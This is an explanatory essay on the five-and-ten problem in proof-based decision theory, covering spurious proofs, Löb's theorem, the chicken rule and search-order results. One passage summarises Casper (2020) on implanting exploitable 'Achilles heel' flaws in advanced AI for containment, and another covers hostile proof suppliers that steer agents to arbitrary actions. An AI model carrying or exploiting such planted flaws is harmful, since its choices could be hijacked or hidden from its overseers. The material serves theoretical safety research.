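A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposed a fix close to the rule in the first row. For each action, the agent finds the highest u for which it can prove that the action yields at least u, then takes the action with the highest bound. The commenter expected this to work because the proof system can't predict the choice, a reason also familiar from the 2010 agent.

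The rule in the last row is Fallenstein's example of a satisficer, an agent that aims only to reach a fixed utility. It has the same structure as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, with G replaced by "U() is at least 7". It is safe because it compares nothing, but this also means it can choose the worse option. If the threshold were 4 instead of 7, the agent could take the five dollars and still meet its goal.

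The problem also affects agents that don't maximize, which matters because a realistic agent can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. Fallenstein's example is the "meliorizer", which takes a fallback action unless it can prove, within a time limit, that some other action yields more. If the fallback is 10 and the alternative is 5, the meliorizer can prove that if it takes the fallback, it gets 1. It then takes the 5, which makes the theorem vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant's agent follows the same rule. Here the rule leads the agent to give up a good default for something worse, even though requiring proof of an improvement sounds cautious.

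### A hostile proof supplier

In Slepnev's 2012 example, the agent A only checks a proof, and a separate program Q does the searching. The world program pays 5 if A(Q()) = 1 and 10 otherwise, where A(Q()) is what the agent returns when Q supplies the proof. The agent follows this rule:

- If the input is a valid proof of "if A(Q()) = a then U() = u, and if A(Q()) ≠ a then U() ≤ u", for some action a and utility u, return a.
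- Otherwise, solve the problem by some other means.

The statement in the first rule is that a yields u and nothing else yields more, so acting on a proof of it seems reasonable. In Slepnev's first draft, the proof referred to the agent's response to that same proof. This can't work, because the proof would have to contain a full copy of itself and more. Having the proof refer instead to Q, the program that generates it, avoids the problem.

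Q is hostile to the agent. Let X be the statement "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". Q enumerates all proofs, looks only for a proof of X, and returns it if it finds one. X and Q refer to each other by quining. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Q eventually reaches it and hands it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
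3. The world pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because A(Q()) ≠ 1 is false.
4. So if X is provable, X is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes 5 when 10 was available. Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't have helped, since the proof is valid and its conclusion is true. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

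In a comment on the post, Nesov traced the danger of Q to how it selects proofs. An ordinary proof shows that action 2 yields 10 and that no other action yields more, and the agent would have accepted it. A normal search takes whichever suitable proof it finds, but Q skips the ordinary ones and keeps searching for the spurious one. Nesov called this "motivated skepticism". Because the agent acts on the proof it receives, this selectivity guarantees that a proof of X would make X true, which is all that Löb's theorem requires. Benson-Tilsen's agent would need to know its search order to get the same guarantee. Nesov also warned that if one takes seriously what an "Oracle AI" (a system that only answers questions) says, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

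Another commenter, orthonormal, asked whether the damage requires a hostile searcher. If the agent does its own search, going through proofs in order of length and acting on the first that shows some action to be best, could someone still write a world program for which a chosen spurious proof always comes first? Slepnev said that he didn't know. A third commenter, gRR, proposed several worlds that search for proofs about the agent and adjust the payoffs accordingly, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments. One argument needed the agent to assume that its proof system was sound, which it can't prove. gRR noticed that another of the proposed worlds never reached the branch that pays 10, whatever agent it contained, so an agent that takes 5 there has not made a mistake.

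Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, treats spurious proofs as a weakness that an adversary could exploit in a highly capable AI system. Casper uses "Achilles heel" to mean a flaw that designers can implant, that persists over time, and that causes bad decisions in rare situations while hardly affecting performance elsewhere. The agent here takes an action whenever it has a proof that it will take that action. If it also formally understands this habit, it can prove that a proof of "I will take *a*" would lead it to take *a*. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it will take *a*. An adversary could present the proof, or the agent could find it unaided. Casper illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem.

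Casper's argument is meant to work for any action, so it has to deal with the contradiction that Benson-Tilsen noted. A footnote does this by having the agent comply only with the first proof it receives that it will take a particular action. If the agent can derive that taking 5 excludes taking 10, then once it has complied with a proof that it will take 5, it won't comply with a proof that it will take 10. The agent's choice therefore depends on which proof it receives first, which helps an adversary who controls the order.

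Casper is less confident that the flaw would last. The most promising way to implant it is to teach the system a mistaken view of decision theory, and the system might later correct that view or build a successor without it. While the flaw lasted, it would matter only when the system encountered a spurious proof, which is why Casper thinks it might help people contain a dangerous system. The paper reports no experiments on this, and Casper sees no special reason to expect an AI system to always follow one coherent set of principles. The paper argues about what would happen to a system that obeyed such proofs, and it gives little reason to think that anyone would build one by accident.

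### Is the agent rigged?

The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes 5". According to the post, the agent can be understood in only two ways. In the first, the agent stops at the first proof that either action pays more. It might then find a proof in favour of 10 before it finds the proof of P, and it can't rule this out in advance, so the step fails. In the second, the agent searches only for a proof of P. The step then holds, but the result is uninteresting because the designer has hard-coded a search for one arbitrary sentence. Such an agent isn't trying to maximize anything, and it will either take 5 or run forever.

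A commenter in the thread denied that the five-and-ten problem is specific to any algorithm. The problem, in the commenter's view, is to work out what the agent could have been thinking in a world where it takes 5, and what an agent that takes 10 should believe about that world. The commenter called the breakdown "not at all inevitable". Running the test usually requires changing the algorithm, the commenter added, and how the changed algorithm fails may be instructive. The original poster wasn't satisfied and asked again how the agent could prove the disputed step.

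The reply leaves that question open, but the design of Demski and Garrabrant's agent settles most of it. The agent doesn't stop at a proof in favour of 10, so the order of proofs doesn't matter. It has a time limit and a default, so it can't run forever. It accepts any statement of the right form with x greater than y, although P is the only one that a consistent system could prove. The objection is still right that the designer decided in advance that a proof would lead to 5 and never to 10. But Fallenstein's meliorizer makes this asymmetry look fairly natural, because any agent that keeps a default action until it can prove that another is better will have it.

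The objection is correct for agents that treat both actions alike. They take 5 only if the search order favours the spurious proof, and a search by length doesn't favour it in a world this simple. When a commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objected that the payoff of taking 10 is just as easy to prove as the payoff of taking 5, the reply was that the agent would probably find the right proof first in simple cases, but that the risk grows as the world becomes more complicated. The five-and-ten argument therefore shows that a sound proof system isn't enough to keep an agent from taking the worse option, and that the rule for searching and stopping matters as much as the logic. It doesn't show that agents that decide by proof generally take the worse option.

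### Limited searches and a little uncertainty

A more technical objection is that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while an agent must limit its search if it is ever to act. If P's only proofs were longer than that limit, the agent would not find one and would take 10. So at line 1, PA can prove only that the agent takes 5 if P has a proof *within the limit*. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to that weaker statement.

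Critch (2016) closes this gap in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* by proving a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. This version implies that the five-and-ten agent takes the five dollars whenever its limit on proof length exceeds a certain threshold. The journal version of the paper, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019), lists formal verification software and theorem provers as examples of the systems it covers.

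The agent can find a proof about the result of its own search before the search is over because the Löbian proof uses the agent's rule for acting on a proof, rather than tracing the search step by step. Tracing the search would take far too long, which is why Slepnev's 2010 agent never learns its own choice in time. The Löbian proof also has to include the length limit, but this takes very little space. In the proof system that Critch uses, a number k takes only about log k symbols to write, so raising the limit barely lengthens the proof, even though it makes the search vastly longer.

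Other critics accept the logic but deny that the situation could arise, since no real agent is certain of its own behaviour. Even an agent that knows its source code perfectly may not know whether its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't help. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that 95% case. Second, uncertainty gives every action some probability, which stops the agent from dividing by zero, but its expectations about unlikely actions can still be unreasonable. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would also do many harmful things, so the agent expects going right to end badly. If it goes left because of that expectation, it has made a mistake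 much like the five-and-ten agent's.

People can have equally strange beliefs about what they won't do. Someone who knows that they will take the ten dollars might think that they would have to be blind to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant note that this belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option, so the person still takes the ten. The formal agent's strange belief is about the better option, so the agent never takes the ten and never finds out that the belief is wrong.

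A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post suggested making the uncertainty deliberate by giving the agent a small chance of changing its mind, so that no proof could exclude any action. Slepnev answered with Newcomb's problem, where the world contains the agent twice, once in the prediction and once in the choice. If both copies use the same random draw, whoever wrote the world program has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out by itself. If they use separate draws, a random change of mind in one copy gives no information about the other, and the agent must still work out how its decision is connected to the prediction.

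Demski and Garrabrant consider a related method from machine learning, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. If the agent can't predict when it will do this, and it faces similar problems often enough, it can learn what each action leads to. But it learns the results of taking an action unpredictably, which may differ from the results of taking the same action as a policy. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might not think an anomaly worth punishing. An agent that learned from this to steal as a policy would not get the job.

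## Taking any action one can prove one will not take: the chicken rule

Slepnev's 2010 agent takes the ten dollars only if its length limit is high enough to allow explosion, and nobody can tell from the world program how high that is. Removing the limit alone doesn't help, because an agent that searches until it has one theorem for each action may stop at a spurious one. In December 2011, Slepnev and Nesov found a way to do without the limit, which Slepnev (2011) presented in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

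A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given program ever stops, which no ordinary program can do in general. Slepnev uses it only as a provability oracle: to learn whether a statement has a proof, the agent asks whether a program that searches all proofs for it would ever stop. The world program U() and the agent program A() can both consult the oracle, and A() works as follows:

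1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it does, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some action has no such theorem, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

In Slepnev's wording, an agent that gives up at step 2 should "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

Step 1 is the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action that PA proves it won't take, making the theorem false. Slepnev describes this as playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov wrote in a comment on the post that he had worked out the rule that April, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He proposed using it here after Slepnev shared a thought experiment about an oracle.

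Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the chicken rule to the standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem. If a program could predict what every program does, another program could run that predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. Similarly, if the agent's proof system proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent takes it. As long as the system is sound, it never proves this, so the agent never has to act on the rule.

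### Two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, A() = 1 again stands for taking only the second box and A() = 2 for taking both.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1000000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1000". Both follow from the text of the world program, whatever A() contains.

**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that PA also proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 42".
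2. Together with Lemma 1, this gives A() = 1 implies 42 = 1000000, so PA proves A() ≠ 1.
3. The chicken rule then makes the agent return 1. (If PA also proves A() ≠ 2 and the agent checks that first, it returns 2.)
4. Either way, PA has proved that the agent won't take the action it takes. A sound system can't do this.

The same argument works for any other wrong utility and for two-boxing. So step 2 of the algorithm finds exactly the two theorems in Lemma 1, and the agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000. The order in which the agent looks for proofs doesn't matter, because it can prove only one utility for each action.

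### Why consistency is not quite enough

Slepnev first wrote that playing chicken would make the system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. For the 2010 agent, consistency was enough because the agent's search was finite and PA could prove what it returned. The new agent's choice depends on the oracle answering "no" to some questions, and PA never proves that a statement has no proof. So the agent can take an action that PA can't prove it takes. A theorem that it won't take that action would then be false, but might not contradict any other theorem.

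Commenters under the post worked out what the argument must assume when there are two actions. Suppose the agent checks one-boxing first. If PA proved A() ≠ 1, it would also prove that this proof exists, and then, from the agent's code, that A() = 1. PA would then be inconsistent, so assuming consistency is enough for the action checked first. But if PA proved A() ≠ 2, it could prove A() = 2 only by also proving that the first check had found no proof of A() ≠ 1.

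This goes wrong if, for example, the agent uses PA with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, this system is consistent, but it is not sound. It proves its own inconsistency, and therefore that every statement has a proof in it. So it proves that the agent's first check succeeds, that A() = 1, and hence that A() ≠ 2. The oracle truthfully reports that there is no proof of A() ≠ 1 but there is a proof of A() ≠ 2, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. It would have taken the second action even if that action had been ruinous, because the utilities play no part in this choice.

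The commenters' result rules out such cases if PA stays consistent when one adds the true axiom that PA is consistent. This assumption is slightly stronger than the consistency of PA, but it follows from PA's soundness, so anyone who trusts PA can accept Lemma 2.

PA cannot prove Lemma 2, because the lemma states that certain statements have no proofs, which implies that PA is consistent. PA also cannot prove the conclusion that A() = 1, because it would then prove A() ≠ 2 and the agent would take both boxes. One commenter thought this refuted the argument, since any system that proves A() = 1 seems to trigger the rule and become unsound. The reply was that the agent can be analysed in a stronger system than the one it consults. If the agent uses PA, then ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is sound and that the agent takes one box. If the agent used ZFC, its analyst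 would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

### The five and the ten again

In the five-and-ten world, taking the ten provably yields a utility of 10, so a proof of the misleading theorem "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" would lead to a proof of A() ≠ 10. An agent that follows the chicken rule would respond to a proof of A() ≠ 10 by taking the ten dollars, which would make that statement false. So if PA is sound, the misleading theorem has no proof. The agent instead proves that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, and it takes the ten.

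The rule also stops the argument from Löb's theorem. In Benson-Tilsen's version, that argument needs PA to prove that if A() = 5 is provable, then A() = 5. Suppose the agent checks the ten first. A proof of A() = 5 gives a proof of A() ≠ 10, so the agent returns 10. PA therefore proves that if A() = 5 is provable, then A() = 10, which is not the implication Löb's theorem requires. If the agent checks the five first, a sound system still can't prove the required implication. If it did, it would also prove A() = 5 by Löb's theorem, and therefore A() ≠ 10, so the agent would again take the ten.

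### What "optimal" means for this agent

An agent in a deterministic world takes only one action, so it is hard to define what makes that action better than the others. Slepnev defines this relative to a formal system, and the agent always returns the action that its system proves optimal, if there is one. The world is still deterministic and includes the agent, but the oracle puts the agent's choice "just out of the formal system's reach".

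Since PA never proves A() ≠ a for any available action a, adding the assumption A() = a to PA causes no contradiction. Each action therefore has a consistent theory of its consequences. One commenter at first thought this solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but then found it less interesting because replacing the agent with an equivalent program too complicated to analyze in PA would give the same result. However, anyone who could find every copy of the agent to replace it would already know how the world depends on the agent. A consistent theory of an action's consequences may also be very strange, as the Troll Bridge problem shows.

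Slepnev's definition of optimality is narrower than it sounds, because step 2 requires an exact utility for every action. The agent therefore gives up in his earlier example, where there is an extra dollar if PA is proved inconsistent, even though PA can prove that the $10 action pays more than the $5 one. A commenter suggested counting an action with no provable utility as worth 0, as long as some other action is provably worth more. Slepnev agreed this would work but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in such worlds.

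He hoped that the worlds in which the agent doesn't give up would roughly match the "fair" problems, where only the agent's action affects the utility. He admitted that he had no strong argument for this.

### Games against a different player

Many of the worlds where the agent gives up contain a second agent. Slepnev's result also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. PA can prove that two identical agents make the same move, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Slepnev had no good solution for players with different algorithms and saw "no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs.

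Even simple cases are easy to get wrong. A commenter asked what happens if the opponent cooperates exactly when it can prove that both players make the same move. Slepnev gave an eight-step argument that his agent would give up and the opponent would defect. He withdrew it after the commenter replied that one step was far too general, since it would also prevent PA from proving that A() equals A().

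The two agents can even fail to cooperate if they differ only in the order in which they apply the chicken rule. Suppose that agent A first checks whether it provably won't defect, while agent B first checks whether it provably won't cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator pays 5, the highest payoff in the game, and the cooperator gets 0. The argument again uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent:

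1. In the extended system, every statement has a PA proof. So A finds a proof that it won't defect, and defects. B finds a proof that it won't cooperate, and cooperates. The extended system therefore proves that A gets 5 and B gets 0.
2. The extended system is consistent and proves everything that PA proves. So 5 is the only utility that PA could prove for A's defection, and 0 is the only one it could prove for B's cooperation.
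3. If PA proves the 5 and also some utility for A's cooperation, A defects, since nothing pays more. The theorem is then true of the actual game, so B must cooperate.
4. But B won't choose to cooperate for 0, because defecting always pays more than that. So A never defects for 5, and it gives up instead.

PA can't rule out the fictitious case in which PA proves everything, so what an agent would do in that case limits what PA can prove about the action the agent checks first. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the utility in the fictitious case is the correct one, or when two agents are identical, because both would make the same move. But when the agents differ, whether they cooperate depends on the order in which they check their actions, which looked like an arbitrary detail of the code. The problem remains if each agent instead responds to the first theorem of the form A()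 ≠ a in a list of all theorems, because the two agents might list the theorems in different orders.

### The rule without an oracle

Nesov describes a version of the rule with a length limit for an agent without an oracle. In Newcomb's problem, the two correct theorems have proofs of length at most L. An agent that checks proofs in order of length therefore finds both by a known point, and it only has to avoid proving what it will do until then. To do this, the agent first runs its proof search for a fixed number of steps. If it proves during this search that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action.

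The fixed number must be large enough to cover indirect disproofs as well. If the agent could prove both that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and that it yields 0, with each proof no longer than L, it could combine them into a proof of A() ≠ 1 only slightly longer than 2L. The initial search must therefore include proofs of that length. The chicken rule then rules out both the disproof and the wrong utility that leads to it. A commenter objected that the number of steps is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might also make the required proofs longer. Nesov granted that this could happen in other worlds, though it doesn't in Newcomb's problem.

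*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) removes programs from the model and represents the agent as a formula of arithmetic that refers to itself through the diagonal lemma. The formula describes an agent that takes an action if it provably won't take it, cooperates if cooperating provably pays more than defecting, and otherwise defects. The agent needs no oracle, because a formula can express whether a proof exists even if no program can determine this. Assuming that PA together with the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent, Nisan proves that the agent never plays chicken, takes the better of two actions with fixed payoffs, and cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof also works when the two moves swap roles, which was harder to show because the formula defects by default. Nisan's first proof of cooperation used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev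 pointed out that it wasn't necessary, and Nisan later found a proof without it.

### Utilities that are real numbers

Step 3 of the algorithm assumes that the agent can tell which utility is highest. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this assumption fails for real numbers. Unlike fractions, real numbers have no standard written form, and no general method can decide whether two descriptions refer to the same real number, even with an oracle. Under the post's proposal, the agent spends a fixed time looking for theorems of the form "if A() = a then U() ≥ u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest u.

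This works in Newcomb's problem without a chicken rule. Once the agent has proved that one-boxing yields at least 1,000,000, it will only take an action for which it has proved at least that much. In a sound system, the theorem about the action it takes is true, so the agent gets at least 1,000,000. That is possible only if it takes one box.

A reply suggested that the agent narrow each action's utility to a range between two fractions and act once the ranges no longer overlap. But that agent could prove early on that it won't one-box, conclude that one-boxing yields exactly 0, and take both boxes. It would need the chicken rule to prevent this.

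Removing the time limit from the original proposal doesn't work either, even if the agent can use a stronger oracle to find the action with the highest provable bound. Suppose the agent reports an error when there is no highest bound. If PA proved that the agent reports an error, it would prove that the agent takes no action. Every action would then have arbitrarily high provable bounds, and the agent would report an error. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent reports an error, so the agent always reports one.

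### Simpler substitutes

A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* also proposed giving each action a small random chance of being taken. Slepnev objected, much as in the five-and-ten case, that the copies of the agent would need correlated randomness, which is unrealistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter then suggested using the randomness only in the proofs, so that the agent would act normally but reason as if each copy had a small, independent chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random.

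Newcomb's problem shows why independent replacements don't work. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes. If it accidentally takes one, the copy in the predictor has almost certainly still chosen two, so the second box is empty. One-boxing then appears to yield 0 and two-boxing 1,000. If the agent normally takes one box, an accidental two-boxer appears to get 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000. Either way two-boxing looks better, just as it does when one holds the prediction fixed. The comparison correctly favors one-boxing only if the same accident affects both copies. Slepnev agreed that assuming this would solve Newcomb's problem but thought the assumption too strong.

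Another proposal was to ignore any conditional whose proof is longer than a proof that its first half is false. Slepnev answered that he could trap the agent with Löb's theorem by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Whether the agent chose well would again depend on the order of its proofs.

A third commenter wanted to reverse the chicken rule, so that the agent ignores any action it provably won't take and chooses the best of the rest. A proof that the agent takes the five dollars would then exclude the ten, and the agent would take the five only because of that proof. The reply compared this to fatalism, since the agent works out what it will do under the laws of nature instead of what it should do.

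### Does the agent cripple itself?

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. The loss is fairly limited, though, because an agent that can't prove what it will do can still prove what follows from each action, which is what it needs in order to choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PA must not prove "I cooperate", but it can prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates". Nesov suggests that controlling an event may consist of being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own action.

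On this view, it might be useful to make other events unpredictable too. Nesov applies this idea to the "agent simulates predictor" problem, where the agent works out a weaker predictor's prediction and takes both boxes regardless. In his version, the predictor predicts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent takes both boxes if a short search proves that the predictor will predict one-boxing. Such a proof would make the prediction false, so in a sound system the short search can't find one. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents, and why it wouldn't learn the prediction by simulating the predictor. Nesov replied that the agent would decide before it had searched long enough to learn the prediction. He did not prove that the method works and listed doing so as an open problem.

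Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule matters because it prevents certain proofs, and the agent can't prove in its own system that those proofs don't exist. But the rule is never triggered in a sound system, so it looks like dead code. Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open, although he proves that some rule of this kind is unavoidable for one class of agents.

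*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule doesn't stop all spurious proofs. An agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. Brain scans might let us prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. We could also prove that if it chooses 10, it pictures 10 beforehand. Choosing 10 would then mean picturing both numbers, which is impossible, and from this contradiction we could derive any utility for choosing 10. A perfect predictor's prediction could replace the mental image. According to the post, the rule doesn't help because the agent never proves anything about its choice, only about something that accompanies it.

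This objection doesn't work against the agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then PA also proves that the agent won't choose 10. The oracle detects any proof that exists, even if nobody has found it yet. The agent would then choose 10, so a sound system can't prove both claims about what the agent pictures. An agent without an oracle is at risk only if its initial search is too short to combine the two claims.

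It is harder to answer the post's more general complaint that the rule is a "hack", which removes one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. Slepnev also wrote that nobody could say exactly what distinguishes a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one, and he avoids the question in his model by ensuring that PA proves at most one utility for each action. That utility is the right one whenever it follows from the world program alone, as it does for the boxes and the dollar bills. In other worlds, the rule guarantees only that PA won't also prove a different one.

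## An agent that knows the order of its own proof search

To see how spurious proofs arise without the chicken rule, Benson-Tilsen removed the rule from Slepnev's oracle agent and fixed the order in which the agent checks possible utilities. MIRI, where he was a research associate, released the paper as a technical report in October 2014. In it, he shows a simple way to calculate what such an agent will do. He also argues that only one kind of search order guarantees the best choice, and that this kind brings back the chicken rule, so a better search order doesn't make the rule unnecessary.

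### The agent and its world

The world program U() is a table that assigns a fixed utility to each action and 0 if the agent never returns an action. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the utility depends only on the action, so any two agents that take the same action get the same utility. He also assumes that the world is transparent, meaning that for every action PA proves the theorem that gives its true utility.

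The agent program A() has a provability oracle and a numbered list of actions. For each action it also has a list of the possible utilities, in the order in which it will check them. It works as follows:

1. Take the first action, a1, and the first utility u on its list. Ask the oracle whether PA proves "if A() = a1 then U() = u".
2. If the answer is yes, keep u as the value of a1. If not, go on to the next utility on the list.
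3. Do the same for every other action.
4. Return the action with the highest kept value. If there is a tie, return the highest-numbered of the tied actions.

The search always ends, even if there are infinitely many possible utilities, because the true utility is somewhere on the list and has a proof.

The order is of utilities, not proofs. The oracle removes the gap between a proof existing and the agent finding it, which Benson-Tilsen had pointed out in the five-and-ten argument. The agent "knows" its order in the sense that the lists are part of its source code, so proofs in PA about what A() returns can use them.

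### Only two values are possible

For any action, the agent can keep only the true utility or the first utility it checks, however long the lists are.

1. PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u" for the true utility u, because the world is transparent. So the agent stops at u if it hasn't already stopped.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at some wrong utility v. Then PA proves both that a yields u and that a yields v, and therefore proves A() ≠ a.
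3. By explosion, PA then proves that a yields any utility at all, including the first one on the list.
4. The agent asks about that one first, so it keeps it.

The rest of the list therefore makes no difference, so an agent that checks 0, 5 and 10 in that order behaves exactly like one that checks 0, 10 and 5. PA can also prove the lemma, as the next proof requires, because each step follows from the agent's code and from facts about provability that PA can prove.

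### Above, dominates, safe

Let u(a) be the true utility of action a and f(a) the first utility the agent checks for it. One value "beats" another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. Benson-Tilsen defines three terms, which in this notation are:

- **Above:** a is above b if u(a) beats u(b). If a is not above b, it is below b.
- **Dominates:** a dominates b if u(a) and f(a) both beat f(b).
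- **Safe:** a is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates a.

The idea behind domination is that if the agent keeps f(b), then a beats b whichever of a's two possible values the agent keeps.

The agent can only take a safe action. To prove this, suppose first that some action b below a dominates a. PA can then reason as follows:

1. If A() ≠ a is provable, the agent keeps f(a) as the value of a. (By explosion, the oracle answers yes to the first question about a.)
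2. The agent keeps either u(b) or f(b) as the value of b. (By the lemma.)
3. Both of these beat f(a), because b dominates a.
4. So if A() ≠ a is provable, then A() ≠ a.
5. A() ≠ a. (By Löb's theorem.)

PA is sound, so the agent does not take a. This is the five-and-ten argument again, but without a doubtful step.

An action can also be unsafe because it fails to dominate some action b above it. Suppose the agent takes such an action a anyway. It must have kept the true utility u(a), because it keeps a wrong value only if PA proves A() ≠ a, which would be false. Since u(b) beats u(a), the agent can't have kept u(b) and still taken a. It must have kept f(b) instead, and u(a) must beat f(b). But a does not dominate b, so f(a) must fail to beat f(b).

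PA can verify that the agent keeps f(b), because the agent keeps it only if the matching theorem has a proof. PA therefore proves that if A() ≠ a is provable, the agent keeps both f(a) and f(b), f(b) is greater, and the agent doesn't take a. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ a, which contradicts the assumption that the agent takes a.

So any action the agent takes is safe, and since it always takes one, at least one safe action exists. It is the only one, so the agent takes it. If a is safe, it dominates every action above it, so none of those is safe. No action below a dominates a, so each of those fails to dominate an action above it and is also unsafe.

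With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when that action's true utility and the first utility checked for it are both higher than the first utility checked for the better action. With more actions, one can go through them once, applying this test to each new action and the current winner, and keeping the winner of each pair. Benson-Tilsen proves that the pairwise results never form a cycle, so the last winner is the action the agent takes. Anyone who knows the true utilities and the first utility checked for each action can therefore predict this agent without an oracle.

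### The same world with different search orders

Suppose a1 truly yields 5, a2 truly yields 10, and the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. The better action, a2, is above a1, so the agent takes a1 only if a1 dominates a2.

Suppose the agent checks 5 first for a1 and 0 first for a2. The true utility of a1 is also 5, so its true and first-checked utilities both exceed the first utility checked for a2. Therefore a1 dominates a2, and the agent takes a1 and gets 5. If PA proves A() ≠ a2, the agent keeps 0 for a2 and 5 for a1, so it doesn't take a2. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof of A() ≠ a2. The oracle then truthfully confirms that "if A() = a2 then U() = 0" has a proof, and the agent never asks about 10 for a2.

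If the agent checks 0 first for both actions, the true utility of a1 is still greater than 0, but its first-checked utility only ties with that of a2. The agent breaks ties in favor of a2, so a1 doesn't dominate a2, and the agent takes a2.

The agent makes the right choice here without comparing the real payoffs. If PA proves A() ≠ a1, the agent keeps 0 for a1 and chooses a2, whether it keeps 0 or 10 for a2. So by Löb's theorem PA proves A() ≠ a1, and the agent keeps a spurious 0 for a1, which is really worth 5. If we swap the two actions' numbers, so that a1 yields 10 and a2 yields 5, the same reasoning makes the agent keep 0 for the better action and take the 5. If an agent checks 0 first for every action, its choice therefore depends on the arbitrary numbering of its actions.

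Now suppose the agent checks 10 first for both actions. To dominate a2, a1 would need a true utility above 10, but its utility is only 5, so the agent takes a2. Swapping the numbers makes no difference this time, because the action worth 5 still can't dominate the other.

The table adds an agent that first checks 11, a utility that this world never pays:

| First utility checked for a1 and a2 | Values the agent keeps for a1 and a2 | Action taken |
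|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | a1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 10 | a2 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | a2 |
| 11 and 11 | 5 and 10 | a2 |

In the third row, the agent keeps a spurious 10 for a1. If PA proves A() ≠ a1, both actions have the value 10 and a2 wins the tie, so by Löb's theorem PA again proves A() ≠ a1. This does no harm, because when one action has a false top value, the agent takes a different action only if that action has the top value too. Only the agent in the last row keeps the true utilities of both actions.

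### How the best search order restores the chicken rule

A designer may know which actions and utilities are possible but not which action yields which utility. According to Benson-Tilsen's corollary, such a designer can guarantee the best choice in every world that fits this knowledge only by making the agent check the highest possible utility first for every action. If there is no highest utility, the agent first checks ∞, a formal symbol that counts as higher than any number.

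This order works because no true utility beats ∞, so no action dominates another, and the safe action is the one above all the others. If the agent instead checks a real maximum first, such as 10, only an action that truly yields 10 can dominate anything, and the agent loses nothing by taking that action.

The argument that no other order works starts from the action b with the lowest first-checked utility, f(b). Suppose some possible utility y is higher than f(b). In some world, another action a truly yields y. Then u(a) is higher than f(b), and so is f(a), because f(b) is the lowest. So a dominates b, and the agent won't take b even if b yields far more than y. To rule this out, f(b) has to be at least as high as every possible utility. Since f(b) is the lowest, the first-checked utilities of all the other actions must be too.

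This argument works only if b can yield a utility higher than y. If y is already the maximum, taking a gives the best possible result and is not a mistake. The corollary therefore holds when there is no maximum utility, but is slightly too strong when there is one. For example, if the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, an agent that checks 10 first for a1 and 5 first for a2 never makes the worse choice. It could wrongly take a1 only if a1's true utility were above 5, since a2 wins a tie at 5. But then a1 would yield 10, the maximum, so taking it would not be a mistake. The agent can't wrongly take a2 either, because 5 is not higher than 10.

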